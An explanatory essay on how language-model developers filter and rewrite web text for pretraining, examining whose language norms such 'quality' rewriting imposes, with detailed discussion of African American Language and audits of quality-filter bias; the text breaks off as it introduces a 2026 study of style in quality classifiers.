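# Whose norms enter the training corpus when a model rewrites text for quality

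## What does it mean to rewrite training text for quality?

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, before its developers tune it to follow instructions. Much of that text comes from the web, and for years developers improved it mainly by removing pages. Since about 2024, many have also asked a language model to rewrite existing documents so they are clearer or better organized, then trained the next model on the results. Papers in the field mostly call this rephrasing. The rewriter is the model that rewrites the text, as distinct from the model that later learns from its output. The source document is the human text given to the rewriter.

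Rewriting changes only the copy of a text in the training corpus. The original recipe or forum post stays online as its author wrote it. But the next model learns from the copy, and a developer who wants "better" copies needs some idea of what better writing is.

### From web page to corpus

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Recent corpora for large models contain roughly 12 to 25 trillion tokens. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) report that the archive held around 250 billion pages, or about 11 petabytes, as of November 2023, and that it grows by three to five billion pages a month.

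Little of this is usable as it comes. Software first extracts the readable text from each page's code, identifies the language and deletes near-duplicates. A quality filter, which is a rule or classifier, then decides which documents stay. Albalak and colleagues break any such filter into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, which can be a crude measure such as its length or a value-laden one such as its estimated likelihood of being a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses the number to decide which documents to keep, for instance all those that score above 0.9.

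The best-performing filters of recent years discard most of the text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a web dataset from NVIDIA, reports that the filters behind two leading open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, remove around 90 percent. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering can remove as much as 99 percent.

### Why developers turned to rewriting

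Developers could be that severe while there was always more web to crawl. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), the first models of the current kind, around 2018, learned from hand-picked collections such as books and Wikipedia. Developers then scaled up to hundreds of gigabytes of web text, and by 2024 to trillions of tokens, which covered most of what a crawler can reach. With little left to add, they put their effort into selecting text.

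Selection leaves far less text than developers now use to train large models. Su and colleagues count about one trillion unique tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu once near-duplicates are removed, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion. Developers can reuse text, but the benefit shrinks after about four passes. Nguyen and colleagues call this problem the "data wall" and cite a forecast that developers will use up the stock of public internet text between 2026 and 2032. When Kimi announced its K2 model, it described human data as a finite "fossil fuel", a phrase borrowed from the researcher Ilya Sutskever.

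Rewriting can salvage pages that a filter would reject, and it can turn one good page into several differently worded ones. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a test of the second use, in which an early version of the model trained on encyclopedia text and then answered short factual questions. It got 23.8 percent right after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. Each fact appeared about as often in every case, so the gain seems to come from the variety of wording.

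Rewritten text works better mixed with natural text than alone. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand small models and found that those trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. With a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster. Developers therefore usually train on both, and the unrewritten part is called mix-in data. Kang and colleagues also distinguish rephrasing from having a model write new textbook chapters from a few keywords. Both produce "synthetic" text, but only rephrasing starts from a particular person's document.

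### What a filter removes and what a rewriter replaces

A filter drops whole documents and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a rewriter can keep every document but replace every sentence. Albalak and colleagues distinguish methods that alter the dataset from methods that alter individual data points. Rewriting fits the second category, but the examples they give are modest edits that delete stray lines or leftover page code.

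The difference between filtering and rewriting matters to anyone checking what a corpus has lost. Suppose a corpus includes fifty threads from a fishing forum. If a filter rejects forty of them, a count by topic or website will show the loss, and the remaining ten will still sound like people who fish. If a rewriter turns all fifty into short encyclopedia articles, the count stays at fifty, and people can see the loss only by comparing the new versions with the originals.

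Kang and colleagues describe rephrasing into a clear, Wikipedia-like style as "akin to an aggressive data filtering or quality enhancement step". That description seems right about what developers want from rephrasing, but it is less accurate about what happens to the text.

The clearest case comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who took web pages that had passed only crude rules and had a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite every one. They added the top-scoring tenth of the rewrites to the top-scoring tenth of the originals. Of the rewrites they kept, 18.3 percent had their source document in the corpus too. The other 81.7 percent came from pages that the filter had rejected, so those pages are present only in the rewriter's words. Nguyen and colleagues call this recycling, and it does return people's discarded pages to the corpus in some form. But some of the pages' content may be lost along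 with their wording, because the method treats each page as a first draft that the rewriter can expand.

They also found almost no relation between the quality score of a page and the score of its rewrite (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would mean identical ordering). The two sets of scores came from different classifiers, which would itself weaken the relation somewhat. Still, how well the original author wrote, as the filter judged it, had little to do with whether the rewrite entered the corpus.

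Most corpora are less lopsided. Nemotron-CC as released contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text, and the mix a model trains on depends on how its developers weight the two.

### How much text developers have rewritten

Niklaus and colleagues say that Su's team "rephrased two trillion tokens" for Nemotron-CC. That figure is the rewriter's output, from an input of about 0.85 trillion tokens. The team ran pages that classifiers scored highly through five different prompts, which expanded 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion. It rewrote low-scoring pages once, in the style of Wikipedia, which shrank them from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion. An author whose page scored highly could thus appear in the corpus six times, once in the original and five times in rewrites.

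For their own dataset, FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages as tutorials, tables, FAQs and math problems. The dataset contains 486 billion tokens in 1.35 billion samples. Their rewriter had only 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the work took about 14,700 GPU hours on NVIDIA H100s. Many organizations besides the largest laboratories could do rewriting on this scale.

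Developers have trained full-scale models on such text as well:

- Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company DatologyAI prepared the data and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. Those are production figures, and the amount the model actually saw may be lower.
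- For a model with a 25-trillion-token training run, NVIDIA applied five rewriting prompts to the second-best tier of pages from 110 crawls and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It also had a model revise English Wikipedia, the very style that earlier rewriters had imitated, "to improve clarity and formatting".
- In NVIDIA's larger successor, which trained on 20 trillion tokens, filtered and synthetic web text together supply about 49 percent of the first training phase and 38 percent of the second, as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) records. Those shares lump selected originals and synthetic versions together.

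The Kimi K2 team gives no total for its 15.5-trillion-token corpus, but it rephrased each large collection of knowledge text at most twice.

One company's rewrites can also end up in another group's training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web data comes mostly from NVIDIA's public releases, including rephrased versions. Its developers repeated the highest-quality and synthetic tiers several times during training and left out the large medium-quality pools, which gave extra weight to whatever preferences NVIDIA's rewriter had.

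### The other way in

Deliberate rewriting is only one way machine-revised prose gets into a corpus. People also run their own posts, articles and product descriptions through writing assistants and publish the result, which crawlers later collect. The newest corpora include text from the period when this was common. NVIDIA used crawls up to mid-2025 for Nemotron 3 Nano, and *Motif 3* (2026), which describes another model, gives March 2026 as the end of data collection. These corpora could therefore include assisted text, but the amount is hard to measure because such text carries no label.

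A developer knows which documents its own rewriter produced and can limit their share. But text that a person polished with an assistant has no label, so it counts as original and may well end up in the data that is supposed to balance the rewrites.

The two routes also differ in how much say the writer has. Someone who uses an assistant asked for help and can refuse a suggestion, while a corpus rewriter applies a fixed prompt to millions of pages without consulting the people who wrote them. An experiment on writing assistants is therefore at best indirect evidence about rewritten corpora. Similarly, knowing which pages a filter rejects doesn't show how a rewriter would have changed them.

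### Whose idea of quality?

Albalak and colleagues observe that some targets for data selection, such as a given language, are well defined, while "high-quality" is quite ambiguous. When Su and colleagues ran two quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, over one Common Crawl snapshot, the classifiers agreed on only 10 percent of the 11.4 million documents that at least one of them rated as high quality.

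Developers answer the charge of arbitrariness by testing. Su and colleagues grouped their pages into tiers by training a partly finished model on each batch and measuring its performance on nine tasks. On this view, text is good if a model that learns from it scores well. This standard is less arbitrary than taste, but somebody chose the tasks, and most of them are exam questions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that some "uninformative" translated documents had received high scores, and gives advertisements and daily conversations as examples. Conversation probably does little to improve a model's score on a science test, but it is highly informative about how people talk to each other.

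The source document's writer has no part in this process. None of these developers describes sending the new version back to the writer for approval, as an editor would, and with so many pages it is hard to see how they could.

A rewrite can change at least four things about a text, and what the author stands to lose depends on which of them it changes. In an invented post on a neighborhood forum, someone writes, "Landlord be raising the rent every spring and the heat still don't work. Keep your money till he fix it." The writer uses African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak.

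A rewriter might change the *language variety*, the systematic form of the language a text uses, and produce "The landlord raises the rent every spring and the heat still doesn't work. Keep your money until he fixes it." This keeps the complaint and the advice but puts them in mainstream American English, the variety that schools and publishers treat as standard. It might change the *register*, the way of writing that goes with a situation or purpose, and turn a warning to neighbors into an encyclopedia entry on rent disputes. It might change the *viewpoint* by writing "Some tenants withhold rent, a practice that landlords oppose," which no longer takes the tenant's side. Or it might change the *values*, what the text treats as good or important, for example by replacing the call to withhold rent with advice to stay courteous and consult the lease.

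A rewrite can change register, viewpoint and values at once, but each change requires different evidence. A change in register is the easiest to establish, because developers state it when they ask for Wikipedia prose, tables or tutorials. Identifying a change in viewpoint requires judging what position a text takes. The Kimi K2 team asks its rewriter for "different perspectives" and then checks that the meaning still matches the source, while Su and colleagues say they did not verify fidelity to the originals. A shift in values is harder still to establish, because one polite line added to a single document doesn't prove it, and a researcher has to look for a drift across thousands.

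A change in language variety is easy to measure, because a linguist can list the forms in a source document and count how many remain after rewriting. But it is the change developers are least likely to notice. Su and colleagues rewrote low-scoring pages to reduce "noise and errors", and the standardized version of the tenant's post would probably pass a check on meaning. Whether "be raising" was an error depends on whose grammar the rewriter applies.

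## What is a language standard, and who sets it?

"Be raising" is correct in the grammar of African American Language. An uninflected "be" before a verb, which linguists call habitual "be," marks something that happens regularly. "He be driving" means that he drives often, perhaps for a living, and it can be true when he isn't driving at the moment. "He driving," with no form of "to be," normally means that he is driving now. Linguists call this the zero copula. Someone who hears both as failed attempts at "he is driving" misses the difference between them.

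The linguist Janice Jackson tested children's understanding of habitual "be" with pictures of two *Sesame Street* characters. Elmo was eating cookies, while Cookie Monster was sick and had none. When she asked who was eating cookies, the children chose Elmo. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the AAL speakers mostly chose Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, while white children mostly still chose Elmo.

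The zero copula follows rules too. William Labov studied recordings of Harlem speakers from the 1960s and found that they could leave out "is" and "are" where mainstream speakers can shorten them. Where mainstream speakers say "he's driving," AAL speakers can say "he driving." But mainstream speakers don't say "I know where he's," and AAL speakers don't say "I know where he." AAL speakers also keep the verb in "I'm driving." This pattern would be hard to explain if they were just forgetting a word.

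The standardized version of the tenant's post, "The landlord raises the rent every spring," kept the meaning, but the words "every spring" made that easy. If the tenant had written only "Landlord be raising the rent," a rewriter that read "be" as a mistake for "is" would have produced "The landlord is raising the rent." That change would have introduced a factual error by turning a regular practice into a single increase.

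### How one variety becomes the standard

Mainstream English owes its position to history and not to better grammar. Haugen (1966), in *Dialect, Language, Nation*, gave an account of such histories that linguists still widely use. It divides the making of a standard into four processes:

- **Selection.** A community, or whoever has power in it, picks a variety as the model.
- **Codification.** Dictionaries, grammars and spelling rules fix the form of that variety. The ideal is "minimal variation in form."
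- **Elaboration.** People extend the variety to new uses, such as law, science and government. Here the ideal is "maximal variation in function."
- **Acceptance.** Enough people adopt the standard to keep it alive, usually because it brings them position or membership in a nation.

Selection is the most openly political of the four. Haugen writes that choosing a group's variety gives that group "a headstart in the race for power and position," and that where an elite already exists, its variety is nearly always chosen. Piedmontese, spoken in northwestern Italy, is distinct enough from Italian to count as a language and has a long written tradition, but people call it a dialect because Italy based its standard on Tuscan.

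Haugen also describes ways to build a standard other than adopting one group's speech, such as combining the most widely used forms. A language model does something similar by default, because it learns the most frequent forms in its training text. But frequency in a web corpus depends on who writes online and in what settings, so this method isn't neutral either.

Some rewriting projects come close to Haugen's two ideals. FinePhrase, for example, contains text for several functions, all written by a single model. Acceptance fits less well, because a national standard fails if people won't learn it, while a rewriter can standardize a million posts without the people who wrote them changing how they write.

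Haugen presents a uniform code mainly as an aid to communication. Milroy and Milroy, in *Authority in Language*, focus more on what a language loses, and describe standardization as the suppression of optional variation. Where speakers have two ways of saying the same thing, the standard allows only one. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, gives the example of "you were" and "you was," and adds that uniformity alone gives no reason to prefer either. Samuel Johnson's dictionary accepted both "soap" and "sope," and English could have settled on "sope."

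Prestige usually decides which forms become standard, and Milroy holds that forms get their prestige from the people who use them. These people need not be at the very top of society. The upper classes of Boston and New York, for example, had no effect on the standard accent of American broadcasting. Milroy thinks that people who communicate widely for a living, such as business people, lawyers and journalists, largely determine a standard. Many of them also write much of the text that a filter might score highly.

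Milroy calls a standard "an idea in the mind" because speech never becomes fully uniform. Printed text gets much closer. A pretraining corpus consists of writing, so near-uniformity is an achievable goal there.

### Why people go along with it

In *English with an Accent*, Rosina Lippi-Green calls the standard a myth, by which she means the belief that there is one uniform spoken English that is inherently better than the rest and that every educated person uses. Sociolinguists call this belief standard language ideology, and Lippi-Green traced how schools, news media, employers and courts spread it and whom it harms. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which landlords turned away callers who "sounded Black."

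Milroy explains why penalizing people for their grammar can seem fair. Most people assume that anyone can learn the correct forms, so they see not using them as a person's own fault. People who would never openly reject an applicant for race or class will do so for grammar, even though grammar is often a proxy for both.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked why people who lose by this arrangement still respect it. In the essays in *Language and Symbolic Power*, he compares speaking to bringing goods to a market. Each way of speaking fetches a price, in jobs or in being taken seriously, and schools and employers do much to set it. Speakers learn to anticipate this and correct themselves, or stay quiet, before anyone tells them to. Even those who never master the prestigious form come to regard it as the legitimate one.

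A quality filter also scores how people write, but it lacks the feature of the market that Bourdieu cared about most, that speakers anticipate how their speech will be valued and adjust it. People who posted on a forum in 2012 could not have anticipated a classifier built in 2024, so they felt no pressure to adjust their writing to it.

In *Verbal Hygiene* (1995), Deborah Cameron is nearly as critical of linguists as of pedants. She uses the term "verbal hygiene" for all the ways people try to clean up or improve language, including complaints about split infinitives, newspaper style guides, and campaigns for nonsexist wording. Linguists like to say that they describe language and leave prescriptivism, the practice of telling people which forms are correct, to others. Cameron replies that judging and adjusting language is a normal part of using it, and that everyone does it. On her view,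 it makes little sense to object to a rewriter because it applies norms, since any editor would. One has to ask which norms it applies, who chose them, and what they are for.

### Does equal grammar mean equal use?

Linguists have a great deal of evidence that every variety of a language follows rules. This descriptive claim doesn't imply the normative claim that every variety deserves equal use in every setting. A person can know that African American Language (AAL) has a consistent grammar and still want pilots and air traffic controllers to share one set of phrases.

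Theorists of standardization accept that language varieties can differ in usefulness. Milroy compares a standard language to standard weights and measures, and says it is far more widely understood than a local dialect. Haugen insists that no language is inherently handicapped, but adds that a variety nobody has used for physics will lack the words for physics until someone supplies them. Smith and colleagues write that all varieties are "equally valid," which combines a claim about grammar with a claim about use. They are right about grammar, but they would still need to argue that all varieties are equally useful.

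Even if a common standard is useful, that also doesn't make other forms mistakes. The descriptive claim therefore matters in practice, because it removes one justification for rewriting. Developers who standardize AAL to fix errors are wrong about what the errors are. They could instead argue that standardizing helps more readers follow the text or helps the next model learn faster, but they would need evidence for that.

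### What sociolinguists say about AI

Sociolinguists have applied these ideas mostly to chatbots. Smith and colleagues ran no new experiment. They reviewed published studies and sorted the findings into five problems:

- Models treat standard American English as the default, and lose most features of other varieties when they reply.
- They serve speakers of other varieties less well.
- When they try to write in those varieties, they often produce caricatures.
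- They let outsiders borrow a community's way of speaking, for profit or to deceive.
- When developers try to avoid the last two problems by keeping models to the standard, they suppress the other varieties.

The first problem bears most directly on rewriting. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the social effects they list are partly predictions.

They conclude that no single behavior is correct for a chatbot. If it always answers in the standard, it reinforces the hierarchy, and if it imitates its user, it risks caricature. They object most to a few companies making the choice. A rewriter faces an easier version of this dilemma because the source document already has a voice, whereas a chatbot has none of its own and must answer in one. The rewriter can keep the tenant's "be raising" without imitating anybody.

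It is also harder than it looks to say whose English a model writes. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) examines the dispute over the word "delve." In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham tweeted that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians answered that they had learned such words at school. *Guardian* columnist Alex Hern then suggested that ChatGPT had picked up the word from workers in Africa who helped train it, since "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

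Ugwuanyi checked this against a large corpus of online news. "Delve into" held steady at about 1.5 to 1.7 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023. The highest rates were in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not Nigeria. Ugwuanyi takes this to refute Hern, which goes a little far, because news is not business correspondence, and a country can rank below Malaysia and still use a word more than Britain does. Still, the data seem to weaken Hern's explanation, and the episode is a good reason not to infer a model's norms from a single word it uses often.

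The people who label training data may have less influence than Hern supposed. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators from several countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, who felt bound by quality instructions that reflected Western norms. Ugwuanyi also says that data cleaning and data generation, which would include rewriting, help to erase variation, but offers no measurements of either.

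Standardization also helped make language models possible. Schneider and Migge point out in *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture* that prediction works well when many texts contain similar word sequences, and that centuries of standardized writing supplied such texts. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) explain in *Versteasch du mi?* (South Tyrolean German for "Do you understand me?") that a model breaks text into tokens according to what was frequent in its training data. A standard English word may be one token, while a dialect word can split into five or six fragments that mean nothing on their own, so the dialect takes more computation to process and the model handles it worse. A developer could therefore have technical reasons to prefer standard text without holding any view about correct speech.

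Platzgummer and colleagues leave open whether models will make each language more uniform. More people revere a standard than use it, and if informal forms turn out to be more frequent, models might reinforce those instead. Rewriting informal text in a standard style makes that hopeful possibility less likely, because it reduces the frequency of informal forms before the model learns from the text.

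A developer who asks a model to rewrite text as clear, Wikipedia-like prose is correcting usage rather than following it, which is much closer to what language academies do. Schneider (2022), in *Multilingualism and AI*, argued that commercial language technology follows the recorded usage of its customers, whereas schools and academies had followed educational or aesthetic norms. That was a fair description of models trained on filtered web text, but it fits models trained on rewritten text less well.

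Developers may not see it that way, because of how they tend to think about language. For *Language Ideology Bias in Conversational Technology*, Höhn, Migge and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who build conversational systems, and held group discussions and did design exercises with them. The dominant view among participants was that language is a tool for conveying information, and this view went along with standard language ideology. The participants knew that language does other things too, so the narrow view seems to come more from the way people build the technology than from ignorance. The research was qualitative and concerned chatbots, so it doesn't show how common the view is among people who prepare training corpora.

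Still, the view would explain a good deal. If language only conveys information, the tenant's post and its standard version are equivalent, because both give the same facts about the landlord, the rent and the broken heating. But the tenant was also addressing neighbors as one of them, and the standard version loses that. Smith and colleagues note that speakers often choose a nonstandard variety to show that they belong. The Kimi K2 team's check that a rewrite still means the same as its source may well catch a wrong fact, but it would probably miss the loss of such a signal.

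### The rewriter and its predecessors

Dictionaries, schoolteachers and copy editors all promote a standard. A dictionary offers a rule without changing the writer's text, while a teacher tries to change how the writer writes. A copy editor changes the text itself, and so is the closest precedent for a model that rewrites text. Unlike a copy editor, the model alters a copy that the author never sees and that carries no byline.

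That difference is partly in the rewriter's favor. Rewriting doesn't shame anyone in front of a class or make them say anything in public. One Nigerian who replied to Graham said that teachers there flogged pupils for speaking their own languages at school, and nothing a developer does to a training corpus compares with that. But the author does lose a say in what the next model learns, and most authors will never know they had one.

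Older standards spread slowly because people had to learn them. Haugen remarks that the process took centuries in much of Europe and that some newer nations compressed it into decades. By contrast, a hundred chips could produce all of FinePhrase in about six days. Uniformity may matter more than volume, though. A single rewriter has the same habits on every page, so any bias it has will add up, whereas the biases of ten thousand copy editors would partly cancel out because their habits differ and some of them like a little dialect. Different companies use different rewriters, but they sometimes share the output.

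Anyone can look up a dictionary's ruling. By contrast, Erdocia, Schneider and Migge (2025), in *Language in the age of AI technology*, stress that technology companies keep their data and working practices closed to researchers. Rewriting is a partial exception, because NVIDIA has released rewritten web text that anyone can read and some teams publish their prompts. But a prompt for "clear" prose leaves the meaning of "clear" up to the model. No one has written that meaning down, so critics have to infer it from thousands of examples.

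When it comes to consent, the rewriting model is more like a school than a copy editor. Children don't choose to learn the standard, and their parents usually have little say in which one they learn. But writers who submit work to a publisher know that someone will edit it, and they normally see the changes before publication.

Authors can also refuse an edit by writing "stet," Latin for "let it stand," in the margin. Even the Real Academia Española, which has overseen Spanish since 1713, has become somewhat open to challenge. For most of its history its members settled questions in private, and they admitted no woman until 1978. It now publishes rulings on social media, where Spanish speakers argue with them, and Erdocia and colleagues report that it has changed some dictionary entries, possibly as a result. An author has no equivalent way to object when a model standardizes their forum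 post. A website can try to block crawlers, but that withdraws the whole page and doesn't let the author allow use of the post only as written.

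## Whose writing do quality filters keep?

Most of the evidence about whose writing reaches a language model comes from audits of quality filters, because researchers have audited filters for longer than they have studied rewriters. These audits also matter for rewriting, since a filter's score often determines which documents a rewriter receives.

### How a classifier filter works

Many of the best-known quality filters are classifiers rather than fixed rules. To build one, a developer picks texts as examples of good writing, takes a random sample of ordinary web pages, and trains a program to tell the two sets apart. The developer then runs the program over the whole crawl and keeps the pages it scores as most similar to the good examples.

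OpenAI built a filter of this kind for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The good examples were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights for a page, and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. Nobody defines good writing in this process. If "gonna" is more common on random web pages than in Wikipedia and books, it will tend to get a negative weight. It might be more common there because of dialect, informality or subject matter, and the classifier can't tell which.

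The DCLM filter works the same way, but its good examples are mostly conversations with GPT-4, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web*. A page written by a human therefore scores well if it resembles a chatbot's answers. FineWeb-Edu uses grades instead of a set of good examples. Its developers had a Llama 3 model grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on this dataset, says that 450,000 pages were graded and that a page needs a score of 3 to be kept.

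The label "high quality" may overstate how good the filtered text is. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier filters help because they discard the lowest-scoring pages, not because the pages they keep resemble the good examples. If so, whose writing scores lowest matters more than whose writing resembles an encyclopedia.

### Audits before 2025

The first large audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined a cruder tool. One of the filters that Google researchers used to make the C4 corpus from a single 2019 crawl drops any page that contains a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. This blocklist removed about 8 percent of documents overall, but 42 percent of those that an automatic detector classed as AAL and 32 percent of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned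 English. It removed these documents because of single words, some of which are obscene in one setting and ordinary in another. A blocklist ignores grammar, so habitual "be" could not have triggered it.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, studied a filter that does respond to style. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on American high school newspapers, because they could estimate the students' circumstances from each school's location. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and matched the schools to census and education data. All the schools used the same website template, so the sample is not representative and probably misses the poorest and richest schools.

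For 968 of the schools, they ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Newspapers scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more educated or more urban places. The effects were modest individually. Any one of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point in a newspaper's average score:

- twice the local home values
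- four times as many students
- 17 percentage points more adults with college degrees
- 14 percentage points more of the county's population in urban areas

These effects add up for a small school in a poor rural area. But public schools scored slightly higher than private ones, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

An article's topic made a much larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words like "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The regression on schools didn't control for topic or length, so some of the advantage of wealthy schools may come from what their students cover rather than how they write.

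Gururangan and colleagues then checked the filter against other standards of quality. It gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets. Its scores for 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for nonnative speakers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, while essays about traveling in groups scored low, perhaps because the latter drew on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. None of these standards is neutral, since examiners and prize juries have biases too, but the filter matched none of them closely, so it is hard to say that it measures quality in any usual sense.

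Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, covered far more of the web. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who ran each site, then ran ten filters on another page from it. Subject matter again mattered more than most other traits. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages with a version of the GPT-3 filter eliminated 33 percent of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top tenth retained 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. People in less prestigious occupations got lower scores, but the relationship was weak, and a country's wealth made no significant difference.

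The filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, partly because organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organizations can pay for editing. The filters that identify English disadvantaged pages from Asia, even after the researchers controlled for topic. Some of those pages mixed languages, and in others the filters apparently misclassified the names of people, places or products as non-English text.

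### African American Language in twelve corpora

*AboutMe* did not cover race or dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language (AAL), using a detector that earlier researchers had trained on tweets. It flagged 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, 0.007 percent in the older RedPajama, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu. The 0.18 percent figure is uncertain, because the document counts listed for RedPajama-v2 would give about 0.39 percent.

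FineWeb-Edu is a filtered selection from a larger corpus, FineWeb, where the detector flagged about 0.03 percent of a sample. The educational filter therefore seems to have cut the share of flagged documents roughly thirtyfold. The counts for C4 also support the 2021 audit. The blocklist reduced the number of flagged documents from 447,032 to 280,604, or 37 percent. The zero copula, as in "he driving," was the most common AAL feature before the blocklist and much rarer after it.

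But many flagged documents weren't AAL. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics checked a sample from C4, with these results:

| Detector's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
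| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector performed worst on the texts it classified with the most confidence. Many of its mistakes were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The annotators thought that 51 percent of the texts that did contain AAL features probably weren't written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-made, and others came from companies trying to sound cool, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below."

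Given these errors, the corpora probably contain even less AAL than the detector flags, unless it also misses a lot of it.

The errors matter more for the second half of the paper, which tests 16 filters. Deas and colleagues took equal numbers of AAL and mainstream documents from RedPajama-v2 and compared their average scores. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including one that identifies English and one that detects toxic language, scored the AAL documents lower and so would be more likely to remove them. The test didn't measure how many documents each filter would remove at the cutoff developers use.

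For this test, a document counted as AAL if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, annotators found AAL features in only about 30 percent of documents above that threshold. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" documents weren't AAL, and many may have been keyword lists that a good filter should score below ordinary prose. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, and at least some filters give short texts lower scores. So the result is consistent with bias against AAL, but weaker evidence of it than "13 of 16" suggests.

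Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their examples of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia's writing is so formal. Subject matter could be part of the explanation. In *AboutMe*, a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages about music, and many of the documents flagged as AAL mention rappers. It can't be the whole explanation, because other filters that drew on Wikipedia did score the AAL documents lower.

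### Register or variety?

Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on AAL from conversation transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above both other sources, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The transcripts are the closest of the three to everyday AAL, so one might expect them to score badly if the filters reacted mainly to AAL grammar. Length can't explain the pattern either, because the lyrics were about seven times as long as the passages of conversation.

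Register thus seems to make a large difference within a single language variety. But the experiment had no mainstream conversations, lyrics or tweets for comparison, so it doesn't rule out bias against AAL. The filters might still score an AAL transcript lower than a mainstream one.

To separate register from variety, a researcher would need pairs of texts that differ in only one of them. For example, one could rewrite the tenant's forum post about the landlord in mainstream English, keep it as a warning to neighbors, and see whether its score rises. None of these audits made this comparison. The opposite test, an encyclopedia entry in AAL, would be harder to arrange because people rarely write AAL in that register.

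That scarcity means that a filter could remove most written AAL just by giving low scores to forum posts, lyrics and casual conversation, even if it didn't respond to grammar. The tenant's post would be removed whether the cause was register or grammar, but the remedy would differ. If register is the cause, developers could keep more informal writing of every kind. If the filter also penalizes AAL grammar, keeping more forum posts would mostly bring back the ones in mainstream English.

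Wettig and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much filters depend on register and topic. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and question-and-answer forums. They then selected pages to match the mix of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter would keep, without using its scores for individual pages. Training on this selection gave up to 84 percent of the benefit of the real filter. Copying the DCLM filter's mix worked considerably less well, so that filter must respond to something finer than topic and format, possibly clarity, grammar or resemblance to a chatbot.

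*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares the corpus before and after filtering for FineWeb-Edu. The filter increased the share of text about education, history and politics, and reduced the share about entertainment, business and travel. The paper does not report a similar check for dialect.

### Style, translation and dialect in 2026

The clearest test of style so far is *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. It covers FineWeb-Edu's filter and two from NVIDIA, all trained on grades that a language model assigned. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had another model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. They then scored both versions.

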